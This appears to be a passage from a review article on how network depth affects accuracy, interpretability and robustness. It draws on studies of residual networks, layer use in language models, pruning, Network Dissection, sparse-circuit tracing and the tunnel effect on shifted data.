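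They found the same problem on ImageNet, a collection with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Going from 18 to 34 layers raised a plain network's error on unseen photographs from 27.9 to 28.5 percent. With residual connections, the same change lowered the error from 27.9 to 25.0 percent. At each depth, the plain and residual networks had the same number of parameters, so the residual connections alone account for the reversal. Training the plain networks three times as long did not fix the problem.

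He and colleagues then trained much deeper residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Error on unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 | 8.75% |
| 32 | 0.46 | 7.51% |
| 44 | 0.66 | 7.17% |
| 56 | 0.85 | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7 | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 19.4 | 7.93% |

The figure for 110 layers is the best of five runs, which averaged 6.61 percent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the 1,202-layer network did worse. The larger network mislabelled fewer than 0.1 percent of its training images, fitting them about as well as the 110-layer network did, so the problem was not degradation. Instead, He and colleagues blamed overfitting, because 19.4 million parameters may be too many for such a small dataset.

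However, residual connections may not cure degradation at every depth. *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020) reports that the original design's training loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the correct labels, rose between 164 and 1,001 layers. Networks with 2,000 layers or more did not begin to learn. This is compatible with the success of the 1,202-layer network, because training loss can rise while a network still labels nearly every training image correctly.

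### Depth after a perfect fit

Either the extra layers or the extra parameters could have caused the 1,202-layer network's additional errors. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, examined the effect of each. They trained residual networks with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, half the usual training set. The networks came in three widths, with 16, 32 or 64 filters in the first stage. Each trained for 500 passes through the data and reached a training loss close to zero.

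At all three widths, the loss on unseen images fell as depth increased and then rose. But among networks that already fitted the training data perfectly, the wider ones did better on unseen images. Extra width and extra depth both add parameters, so the number of parameters alone cannot explain why the deepest networks did worse. This weakens the suggestion that the 1,202-layer network was simply too large.

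The position of the extra layers also mattered. These networks process an image in four stages, each at a lower resolution than the one before, and beyond 34 layers all the extra layers went into the third stage. Nichani and colleagues found that lengthening the third stage gave worse results than lengthening the first. Enlarging the filters in 10-layer and 18-layer networks also raised the loss on unseen images, so changes other than extra depth can have this effect.

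The U-shaped curve applies to networks that fit their training data perfectly. Before that point, extra layers can help a network correct its remaining mistakes, and those corrections often carry over to new images. Once no mistakes remain, many functions fit the training data equally well, and further layers affect only which of them training finds. Among networks with just eight filters in the first stage, for example, even the deepest had not reached zero training loss, and their loss on unseen images levelled off without clearly rising. Nichani and colleagues make the same point about EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers that improved with depth but did not fit its training data perfectly.

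### A linear account of the U-shaped curve

To explain the curve, Nichani and colleagues analysed a simpler system, an infinitely wide convolutional network without the function f between its layers. Training such a network gives the same predictions as a kernel method, which labels a new image according to its similarity to the training images. The similarity between images x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = Σ Θ(i, j) xᵢ x′ⱼ,

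where the sum runs over every pair of pixels i and j, and Θ is a table giving the weight of each pair. The network's depth and design determine Θ, whatever the training data.

In a simple example, an image is a single row of three pixels and the network averages all its values at the end. With no convolutional layers, every entry in Θ is 1, so the similarity between two images is the product of their total brightnesses, regardless of their shapes. If each filter covers three pixels, every added layer replaces each entry with the sum of itself and its neighbours on the same diagonal. It also multiplies Θ by a constant, which doesn't affect the predictions. Ignoring that constant, the rows of Θ after one layer are (2, 2, 1), (2, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 2).

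After ten layers, the entry comparing the middle pixel with itself is 8,119, the entries comparing it with its neighbours are 1,024, and the entry comparing the two outer pixels is 1. As depth increases further, only comparisons between pixels at the same position in the two images still matter, so the method ignores how nearby pixels vary together. Recognising an object usually depends on groups of nearby pixels, so an intermediate depth should work best.

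Nichani and colleagues tested this on 100 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1. They fitted the linear model to ten images at a time and measured its loss on all 100. The loss again fell and then rose with depth, and was lowest near the depth where Θ best matched the linear rule that fits all 100 images.

This account does not cover all of the experiments. It depends on how the network treats the edges of an image. If the filters wrap around from one edge to the other, Θ stays the same at every depth, so the linear account predicts no curve. Nichani and colleagues found a U-shaped curve in infinitely wide networks that keep the function f, using 250 photographs of planes and 250 of trucks, and accuracy also fell beyond a certain depth. However, they did not extend the proof to those networks, and it is still not known why finite residual networks follow the same curve.

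### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

When a deep network is more accurate than a shallow one of the same size, the shallow network may be unable to represent such an accurate function, or training may fail to find one that it can represent. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, distinguished between these possibilities by training shallow networks to imitate deep ones.

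An imitating network learns from the raw scores the deep network gives each class, before softmax turns them into probabilities. These scores contain more information than a label. For a photograph of a dog, the label is just "dog", but the scores also show that the photograph looks more like a cat than a truck.

Ba and Caruana's main test was to identify each basic sound in TIMIT, a set of speech recordings. A network with three hidden layers and about 12 million parameters had an error rate of 21.9 percent. A network of the same size with one hidden layer had an error rate of 23.1 percent when trained on the original labels, but 21.6 percent when trained to imitate a group of nine deep convolutional networks. So a network with one hidden layer could represent a function as accurate as the deeper network's, but training on the original labels had not found it. Much larger shallow networks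 did no better on those labels, including one with 180 million parameters and an error rate of 23.6 percent.

On speech, the shallow imitating network needed 180 million parameters to reach an error of 20.0 percent, close to the 19.5 percent of a single deep convolutional network with 13 million. On CIFAR-10, Ba and Caruana had to give the imitating network a convolutional layer and about 30 times as many parameters as the deep network. Its error was still 14.2 percent, compared with 12.0 percent for the deep network. They concluded that depth may make learning easier but may not always be essential.

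Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, repeated the photograph test with stronger deep networks and a fixed limit on size. A group of 16 deep networks, which together reached 93.8 percent accuracy, provided the scores to imitate. An automated search chose the training settings for each network, to reduce the chance that a shallow one did badly only because of poor settings. These are the accuracies of networks with about 10 million parameters:

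| Convolutional layers | Learned from labels | Learned by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 92.6% |

Imitation helped at every depth, but it helped the shallowest networks most, narrowing the gap between one layer and four from 7.2 points to 5.3. So at least a quarter of the benefit of depth here came from making a good function easier to learn. The rest may reflect limits on what a shallow network of this size can represent, although a better training method might narrow the gap further. Extra parameters did not make up for missing layers. A network with one convolutional layer and 31.6 million parameters reached 87.7 percent, slightly less than one with two convolutional layers and 1 million parameters.

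The benefit of adding layers also depended on their type and ran out quickly. An imitating network with four convolutional layers came within 0.2 points of the best single deep network, which had eight. Without convolutional layers, networks with two hidden layers reached 74.3 percent accuracy, while those with five reached only 71.5 percent. Urban and colleagues found that networks need several convolutional layers to be accurate on photographs, but not as many as the networks they imitate.

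### How language models use their later layers

Deeper language models usually perform better. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared 132 publicly available models and found that depth predicted benchmark scores even after allowing for width. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of depth, because larger models often also receive more training. The researchers therefore examined what the extra layers do in several models.

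Their main method was to skip a layer, leaving out what it adds and running the rest of the model as usual. Residual connections make this possible. They did this with Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, as it processed grade-school maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers computed, much more than skipping one in the second half did.

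Yet skipping a later layer altered the prediction of the next word about as much as skipping an early one, but had little effect on predictions further along in the text. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the current prediction and does not compute intermediate results for later use. The model did not rely more on its later layers for harder maths problems or for questions that require more steps of reasoning.

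They also tested whether a deeper model does anything new with its extra layers. They took two models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 28 and 48 layers, and tried to predict the activations of each layer in the deeper model from those of each layer in the shallower one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative position, such as halfway through each model. The deeper model therefore seems to spread similar computations over more, smaller steps. This test covered only one pair of models, and Qwen 3 32B was an exception to the general pattern because it used all its layers.

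Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the point at which a model's layers switch from mostly erasing existing information to mostly strengthening it. On grade-school maths problems, the switch came 75 percent of the way through a 28-layer Qwen model and 73 percent of the way through a 64-layer one. It came no later in models trained to reason at length. The percentage depends on the measure used. The 64-layer model's provisional prediction began to resemble its final one only after 92 to 95 percent of the layers, though Hu and colleagues describe such prediction-based measures as somewhat unstable.

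One likely reason that later layers change so little is that each layer adds its output to a running total that grows with depth, so an addition of a given size matters less and less. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) describes how very late layers nearly copy their input, and reports experiments in which the layers of deeper models were less useful and more redundant.

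Another 2026 paper, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, finds that a language model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its depth, so each doubling of depth reduces the loss by half as much as the previous doubling. The paper proposes that this happens because many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors.

The depth at which extra layers stop helping depends partly on the architecture. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, trained narrow language models with 48 to 512 layers, changing only the number of layers. With the standard design, the loss on unseen text stopped improving after 256 layers and was worse at 512. They then tried a design that adjusts how strongly each layer reads from the running total, and how much it adds to it, according to the layer's position. With this design, the loss kept falling almost steadily up to 512 layers.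 The greatest useful depth may also depend on width, since Fahim and Karim estimate that doubling a model's width raises it by only about 36 percent.

### Removing layers from finished models

If later layers only made small refinements, removing some of them should do little harm. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that the harm depends on the task. They removed a quarter of the layers from several language models, then retrained the shortened models on answers written by the originals. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept about 90 percent of its original score on multiple-choice tests. On tasks that required writing out an answer, such as maths and code, it kept only 63 percent.

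More focused retraining did not restore the original accuracy. When Shrestha and colleagues retrained every parameter on grade-school maths problems, the shortened Llama model solved at most 51.5 percent of new problems, compared with 79.3 percent for the original. The shortened Qwen model reached 65.2 percent, down from 89.4, and the shortened Mistral model reached 11.3 percent, down from 46.1.

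Removing layers also hurt performance on short answers. In a test of 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, a model had to produce only the first piece of the answer. Removing one layer near the middle of the Llama model sharply reduced its accuracy. In the Qwen model, removing deeper layers caused frequent mistakes in simple arithmetic. These results suggest that the later layers do more than refine the answer, even if they change the signal only slightly.

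These experiments show how much a finished model relies on its layers, not how well a shallower model would do if trained from the start. The remaining layers had learned to work with the missing ones, and the retraining used far less data than the original training. Other researchers cut a model to half its depth, and even after retraining on about 94 billion tokens (pieces of text), it kept only 49 percent of the original score on the maths problems. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

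### Large gains in reinforcement learning

Some of the largest gains from depth come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. Networks for such tasks usually have two to five layers, and earlier attempts to add layers helped little or made the networks worse. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained networks with 4 to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots. The agents received no demonstrations and learned by predicting which goals their actions would lead to. Their score was the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that they spent near a goal.

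Networks of up to 64 layers scored two to five times as high as four-layer networks on tasks with a robot arm, over 20 times as high in some long mazes and over 50 times as high on some tasks with a humanoid robot. The scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising gradually. With four layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 it walked there upright. An agent with 256 layers learned to vault over a wall that stood in its way in a maze.

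In all three environments where Wang and colleagues compared depth with width, an eight-layer network with 256 units per layer beat a four-layer network with 2,048 units per layer, even though the wider network had many more parameters. The deep networks needed residual connections and normalisation to train stably, so adding layers to an ordinary reinforcement-learning network might not help.

Wang and colleagues tested the agents on the kinds of task they had trained on, so the gains apply to familiar conditions. They don't contradict the U-shaped curve for photographs. The image networks were trained repeatedly on the same 25,000 photographs until they fitted them perfectly, and extra layers started to hurt after that point. The agents kept gathering new experience as they learned, so they may never reach a perfect fit.

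## How well people and automated tests can explain deeper networks

If extra layers make a network harder to explain, people should struggle more to work out what the parts of a deeper network do. Researchers have tested this on image classifiers by checking whether individual units have recognisable meanings. In language models, they have also traced how groups of units produce an answer.

### Counting the concepts that units detect

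*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced an automated way to count the recognisable concepts in a layer. The method uses a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers.

For each image, a convolutional unit produces a grid of values, one per location. The test finds a threshold that the unit's values exceed at only 0.5 percent of all locations. It then enlarges each grid to the size of its image, marks the region above the threshold, and compares the marked regions with the regions labelled for each concept. The score for a concept is the area that the marked and labelled regions share, divided by the area they cover together.

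Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 100 pixels, lamps cover 200, and 50 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 250 pixels, so the score is 50/250, or 0.2. Any score above 0.04 makes the unit a detector, so this one is a lamp detector. If a unit scores above 0.04 for several concepts, only the highest-scoring one counts. The result for the layer is the number of distinct concepts with at least one detector, so ten lamp detectors add only one to the total.

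The 0.04 threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8 percent of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not how the networks rank.

In another test, people judged whether the automatic labels were good descriptions of the image regions that activated each unit most. The test used AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, and covered only units that people could already interpret. People accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71 percent in the fifth. They accepted 82 and 91 percent of the labels written by other people for those layers.

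### What the ranking of networks says about depth

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, compared the last convolutional layers of five kinds of image classifier. ResNet detected the largest number of distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues concluded that deeper architectures seem to be more interpretable, the opposite of what the popular argument predicts.

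However, the ranking does not quite follow the number of layers. The 161-layer DenseNet ranked below the 152-layer ResNet, and the 22-layer GoogLeNet ranked below the 16-layer VGG. Dividing the number of concepts by the number of units in the layer also changes the order, putting VGG first. Zhou and colleagues prefer the plain count because it reflects the range of concepts a network can detect, but they acknowledge that it may favour large networks. A layer with more units has more chances to match one of the 1,197 concepts.

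Zhou and colleagues also compared layers within a single network, an AlexNet trained to recognise places. People identified two object detectors among the 96 units of the first layer and 114 among the 256 units of the fifth. Early layers mostly detected colours and textures. Later layers therefore tend to respond to more complex things, but this doesn't show that adding layers makes a network's units easier to understand.

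The study tested width more directly. Tripling the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, from 256 to 768, produced many more distinct concepts, while accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. The researchers never varied depth alone. They had also replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with a single output layer, so the wider network had more recognisable concepts and fewer layers.

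Some changes had large effects on the number of distinct concepts without changing depth. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units. The mixtures contain the same information, and the next layer can undo the mixing, so the network can still give the same outputs, but the number of distinct concepts fell by 80 percent. When the researchers retrained the later layers, the network reached 51.7 percent accuracy with the mixed units and 51.9 percent with the original ones. Two networks with the same depth and almost the same accuracy can therefore differ fivefold on this measure.

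Batch normalisation also significantly reduced the number of concepts networks detected, although accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 percent. Networks trained to recognise places detected more concepts than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because recognising a place often involves recognising several objects in it.

### Asking people to predict what activates a unit

A unit might match a label without people being able to predict how it will respond to a new image. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people make such predictions. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two other images would activate it more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

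The study covered 767 randomly chosen units from nine models and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people, of which about 76,000 passed all the quality checks. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network with 89 million. They also included ResNet-50, a wider version of it, the 201-layer DenseNet-201 and a vision transformer.

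When the example images were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, and the two newest designs were slightly harder to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant differences between the models, although DenseNet-201 has about nine times as many layers as GoogLeNet. The models classified about 60 to 85 percent of images correctly, but this accuracy was unrelated to how well people predicted their units' responses from photographs.

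For most models, a layer's position also made little difference to people's scores. The exceptions were two models trained on 400 million examples with a method called CLIP, whose later layers were clearly easier to interpret than early ones. The same two architectures showed a much weaker pattern when trained on about a million images. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and early ones harder.

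The score of 80 percent overstates how well people understood the units. In the basic trials, people chose between one of the images that activated the unit most in all of ImageNet and one of those that activated it least. The researchers repeated the test with less extreme images for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. Performance dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of activations, and fell further at the 95th and 85th. Units that were easy to predict in the basic trials were not reliably easy to predict with these images. People could often recognise what activated a unit most strongly, but they knew much less about its usual behaviour.

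### Explanation methods and architecture

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested feature visualisation, a post-hoc method in which a computer generates images that activate a unit as strongly as possible. For every model, these synthetic images helped people less than real photographs did. In the harder trials, people who saw the synthetic images did little better than chance.

The synthetic images varied more in usefulness between models. They helped people considerably more with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks than with an ordinary ResNet-50, although the two have the same layers. They also tended to help less with models that classified images more accurately.

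A low score with feature visualisation does not necessarily mean that the network is unusually opaque, because researchers had refined the method mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a procedure to adjust its most important settings for each model, but they could not revisit every choice. They left vision transformers out of this part of the study because there was no generally accepted way to generate the images for them. Gradient-based saliency maps also depend on the architecture, since residual connections reduce the shattering of gradients in deep networks.

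### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues found more recognisable concepts in deeper networks, while Zimmermann and colleagues found that people understood units in newer and larger networks no better. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Suppose one layer has 2,000 units that detect 200 distinct concepts, and another has 250 units that detect 80. The first layer detects more concepts, but only one for every ten units, compared with about one for every three in the second. A unit chosen at random from the first layer could well be harder to understand.

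Zimmermann and colleagues chose units at random, so their results are more comparable to the number of concepts per unit than to the total number of concepts. ResNet did not rank first in concepts per unit in the earlier study either. A larger network may therefore represent more concepts without its typical unit being any easier to understand.

The two tests can also give different results for the same unit. Network Dissection cannot identify a detector for the corner of a room if its images have no label for that concept, but a person might quickly see what the unit's strongest images have in common. Conversely, a unit may overlap with horses just enough to pass the 0.04 threshold while responding to many other things. The studies also tested different layers, with the ranking of architectures using only the last convolutional layer and the human test using layers throughout each network.

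Both studies compared architectures that differ in width, connections and parameter count as well as depth. To isolate the effect of depth, a study could train the same design with, say, 20, 50 and 100 layers of equal width on the same images, and measure both the number of concepts and the accuracy of people's predictions.

Neither test establishes whether people understand a whole decision. In the two-unit XOR network, one hidden unit is active only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the other only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. A person could predict both units' activity perfectly and still not know how the network combines them. To explain the decision, the person would also need to follow the connections between units.

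### Language models with few connections

In an ordinary language model, each unit has thousands of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models to have far fewer connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

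Gao and colleagues trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of units and the connections between them, that could do the task well. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value so that it could not respond to the input. They measured explainability by the average number of connections in these circuits, because fewer connections give people less to follow.

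The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, which indicates that the rest of the model could not easily do the task without it.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. Near the start of the model, one unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In layer 10, an attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the position where the quoted text must end. The model then predicts the matching mark. Because the important steps happen in only two layers, a person can follow this circuit without understanding the layers in between.

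Circuits for more complex tasks were harder to explain. In the circuit for counting nested brackets, the main components had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues thought it would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. They still understood it well enough to predict that very long lists would cause errors. They examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

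### The cost of sparsity

These experiments show a trade-off between capability and explainability. For a model of a given size, removing more connections made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. However, this trade-off came from changing the number of connections while the number of layers stayed the same.

A larger network can be both more capable and easier to explain. When Gao and colleagues widened a model without increasing its number of nonzero weights, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank. Each unit then had fewer connections on average, and there were more possible places for those connections. The researchers changed the model's width, so the result doesn't show what adding layers would do.

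Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as ordinary models of similar ability. This is partly because current AI chips multiply full tables of numbers efficiently but gain little from zeros scattered through a table. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect such models to match the most capable ordinary ones.

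Gao and colleagues therefore tried to explain an ordinary four-layer model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In the quotation-mark task, they changed the sparse model's signal from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to choose a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, and they describe these results as preliminary.

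### Whether small circuits match the model

A small circuit is a useful explanation only if the full model works the same way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' method on models trained on short stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, as Gao and colleagues had found, although the difference was less clear on one of the three tasks.

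Drori then searched for circuits that perform a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 units that followed it with over 95 percent accuracy. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about ten units. The search can apparently create a behaviour that the full model doesn't have by choosing which parts of the model to remove.

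Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". During the search for circuits, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81 percent of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. But many of the circuits were wrong on nearly all such sentences, which means they had used the opposite of the second name's gender.

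Drori set the removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with average values, which may produce more faithful circuits. Drori regards the results as evidence against this way of finding circuits, not against sparse training itself.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the problem by examining one weight at a time in the full model. They set the weight to zero and recorded where in a text the predictions changed. A separate language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

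To pass, a rule had to apply to at most half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25 percent. The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed reliably on new text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
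| Sparse, trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on short stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The two models trained on short stories have the same architecture, so depth cannot explain why weights in the sparse model were over six times as likely to have a reliable rule. But even in the best model, 85 percent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Some weights may have a clear role that a short rule about nearby words cannot express.

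### Tracing circuits through many layers

Most language models are not sparse, so researchers need other ways to trace their computations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the feed-forward networks in a model with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are easier to interpret because they more often respond to a single concept. For a given prompt, the researchers can graph how the active units influence one another and the answer. They test the graph by suppressing some of the units' concepts in the original model and observing what changes.

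The replacement only approximates the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it in an 18-layer model, on prompts where the original predicted the next word correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The best version, with ten million replacement units, predicted the same next word as the original half the time. Errors can build up because each layer works from the approximate output of the layers before it.

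This could make deeper models harder to trace. For example, the 18-layer model has 17 feed-forward networks. If replacing each one preserved the answer 96 percent of the time, independently of the others, replacing all 17 would preserve it about 50 percent of the time. Replacing 34 would preserve it about 25 percent of the time. But real errors are not independent, and each layer of a deeper model may do less, as Csordás and colleagues found for two Qwen models. Ameisen and colleagues did not test models that differed only in depth.

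To study a single prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly. Nobody can interpret these corrections, and they do not guarantee that the two models work the same way. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed more with each further layer. With this method, claims about how one layer affects the next are therefore more reliable than claims about a long chain of layers.

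The apparent length of a chain also depends on the tool. For a prompt about capital cities, one kind of replacement, with separate units for each layer, gave paths averaging 3.7 steps from input to output. Another kind, whose units can contribute to all later layers, gave an average of 2.3, partly by combining units that repeated the same concept, such as a chain of seven units for "Copenhagen". The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it hid a sequence in which units for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another, which may be part of how the original model works.

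*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated units for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas signal with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although it also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

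As of March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One major gap is that the method takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, without explaining why. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because "B" was marked as the correct option, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

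Tracing may not always need replacement units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's original feed-forward units can describe its computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into simpler parts. They built a tracing method that uses the original units. Ameisen and colleagues had found original units clearly worse than their replacements, but their replacements came from a different tool, and they also measured how easy the units were to interpret. Using the original units would at least avoid the replacement errors that build up from layer to layer.

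## What happens on shifted data as layers are added

If the popular argument is right, deeper networks should lose more accuracy than shallow ones when the data change. Some experiments on small image classifiers support this prediction, but experiments on language models of a fixed size suggest the opposite. None of them measured explainability, though the image experiments show what the harmful layers are doing.

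### Layers that compress

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, attached linear probes to every layer of trained image classifiers. In a 19-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on layer 7 already reached at least 95 percent of the network's final accuracy. Probes on the same architecture reached that level at layer 8 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and at layer 7 for CINIC-10, a larger dataset with ten classes.

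Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the extractor, because they separate the classes, and the remaining layers the tunnel. The tunnel adds little accuracy but compresses the activations. To measure the compression, the researchers counted the directions in which a layer's activations have at least a thousandth of the variance of the most variable direction. In the VGG network's tunnel, the count fell to about ten, the number of classes. The activations for images of the same class also moved closer together, while the classes moved further apart.

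Compression discards details that the original task doesn't need. Suppose a network has to tell cats from trucks. An early layer may encode whether a cat is striped, while a late layer gives nearly the same activations for every cat. The network recognises cats just as well, but its late layers can't be used to tell striped cats from plain ones.

Masarczyk and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 6 to 12 layers of 1,024 units on CIFAR-10. The tunnel began at the fourth layer in all of them, so extra layers only lengthened the tunnel. Similarly, 16-layer and 19-layer VGG networks both needed seven layers to separate the classes.

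The researchers then tested whether each layer's activations were useful for a different task. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained new probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels and did worse on the new classes. Removing the residual connections from ResNets made the decline steeper.

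The network still depends on the tunnel, however. Its accuracy dropped sharply when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's layers to their values before training. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), an earlier study that also reset layers, found that only a few were critical when a big network learned an easy task. The two results are compatible if a network can tolerate resetting one late layer but not many at once.

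Even so, a network trained without these layers may not need them. In another experiment, Masarczyk and colleagues trained shorter versions of the VGG network from scratch. Versions with at least as many layers as the full network's extractor performed about as well as the full network on familiar data.

### The share of accuracy that survives to the last layer

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, investigated how general the tunnel effect is. They trained 64 networks, tested each on eight other datasets, and fitted 8,604 probes in total. For each network and dataset, they calculated the share of performance retained,

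r = 100 × (last-layer accuracy / best-layer accuracy),

where both accuracies come from probes on the new dataset and the last layer is the one just before the output. If the best probe is right 60 percent of the time and the last-layer probe 45 percent, r is 100 × 45/60, or 75 percent. The late layers have then cost the network a quarter of its best accuracy on the new data.

To test the effect of depth, Harun and colleagues compared 11-layer and 17-layer versions of a modified VGG network in 48 matched pairs. Average r fell from 89.19 percent in the 11-layer versions to 69.41 percent in the 17-layer versions. This is among the most direct evidence that depth can hurt performance on new data, although the extra layers also added parameters.

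The fall in r probably exaggerates the harm. If the best layer of an 11-layer network reaches 50 percent accuracy and the last layer reaches 45 percent, r is 90 percent. If the best layer of a 17-layer network reaches 60 percent and the last layer again reaches 45 percent, r is only 75 percent, even though the last layers of the two networks are equally accurate.

A second measure avoids this problem. Harun and colleagues subtracted the accuracy of random guessing from the last layer's accuracy on familiar data and on the new data, then multiplied the two results. This score fell from 0.28 with 11 layers to 0.25 with 17, which they class as a small effect. If both networks' accuracy on familiar data had been 0.6 above chance, their accuracy on the new data would have been about 0.47 and 0.42 above chance, a relative loss of about 11 percent. The relative fall in r was twice as large.

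Greater depth does not always lower the retained share, either. In *Unpacking Softmax*, a follow-up to the tunnel study, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) measured the normalised drop from the best layer to the last in accuracy on other data. For ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, the drop was 19 percent with 18 layers and 16 percent with 34. For those trained on ImageNet-100, which has 100 ImageNet classes, it was 6 percent with 34 layers and 5 percent with 50. Unlike the VGG networks, these networks have residual connections.

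### Training data and the strength of the tunnel

Harun and colleagues found several changes that affected r about as much as depth did.

| Change | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing depth from 11 to 17 layers | 89.19% | 69.41% |
| Randomly cropping and flipping the training images | 64.26% | 78.41% |
| Shrinking the images less in the early layers | 64.85% | 84.40% |

The last change removed two pooling steps, which reduce an image's resolution as it passes through the network. Removing them left the number of layers that learn unchanged but raised r by almost as much as six extra layers had lowered it. In one 11-layer network, it eliminated the tunnel on all eight datasets.

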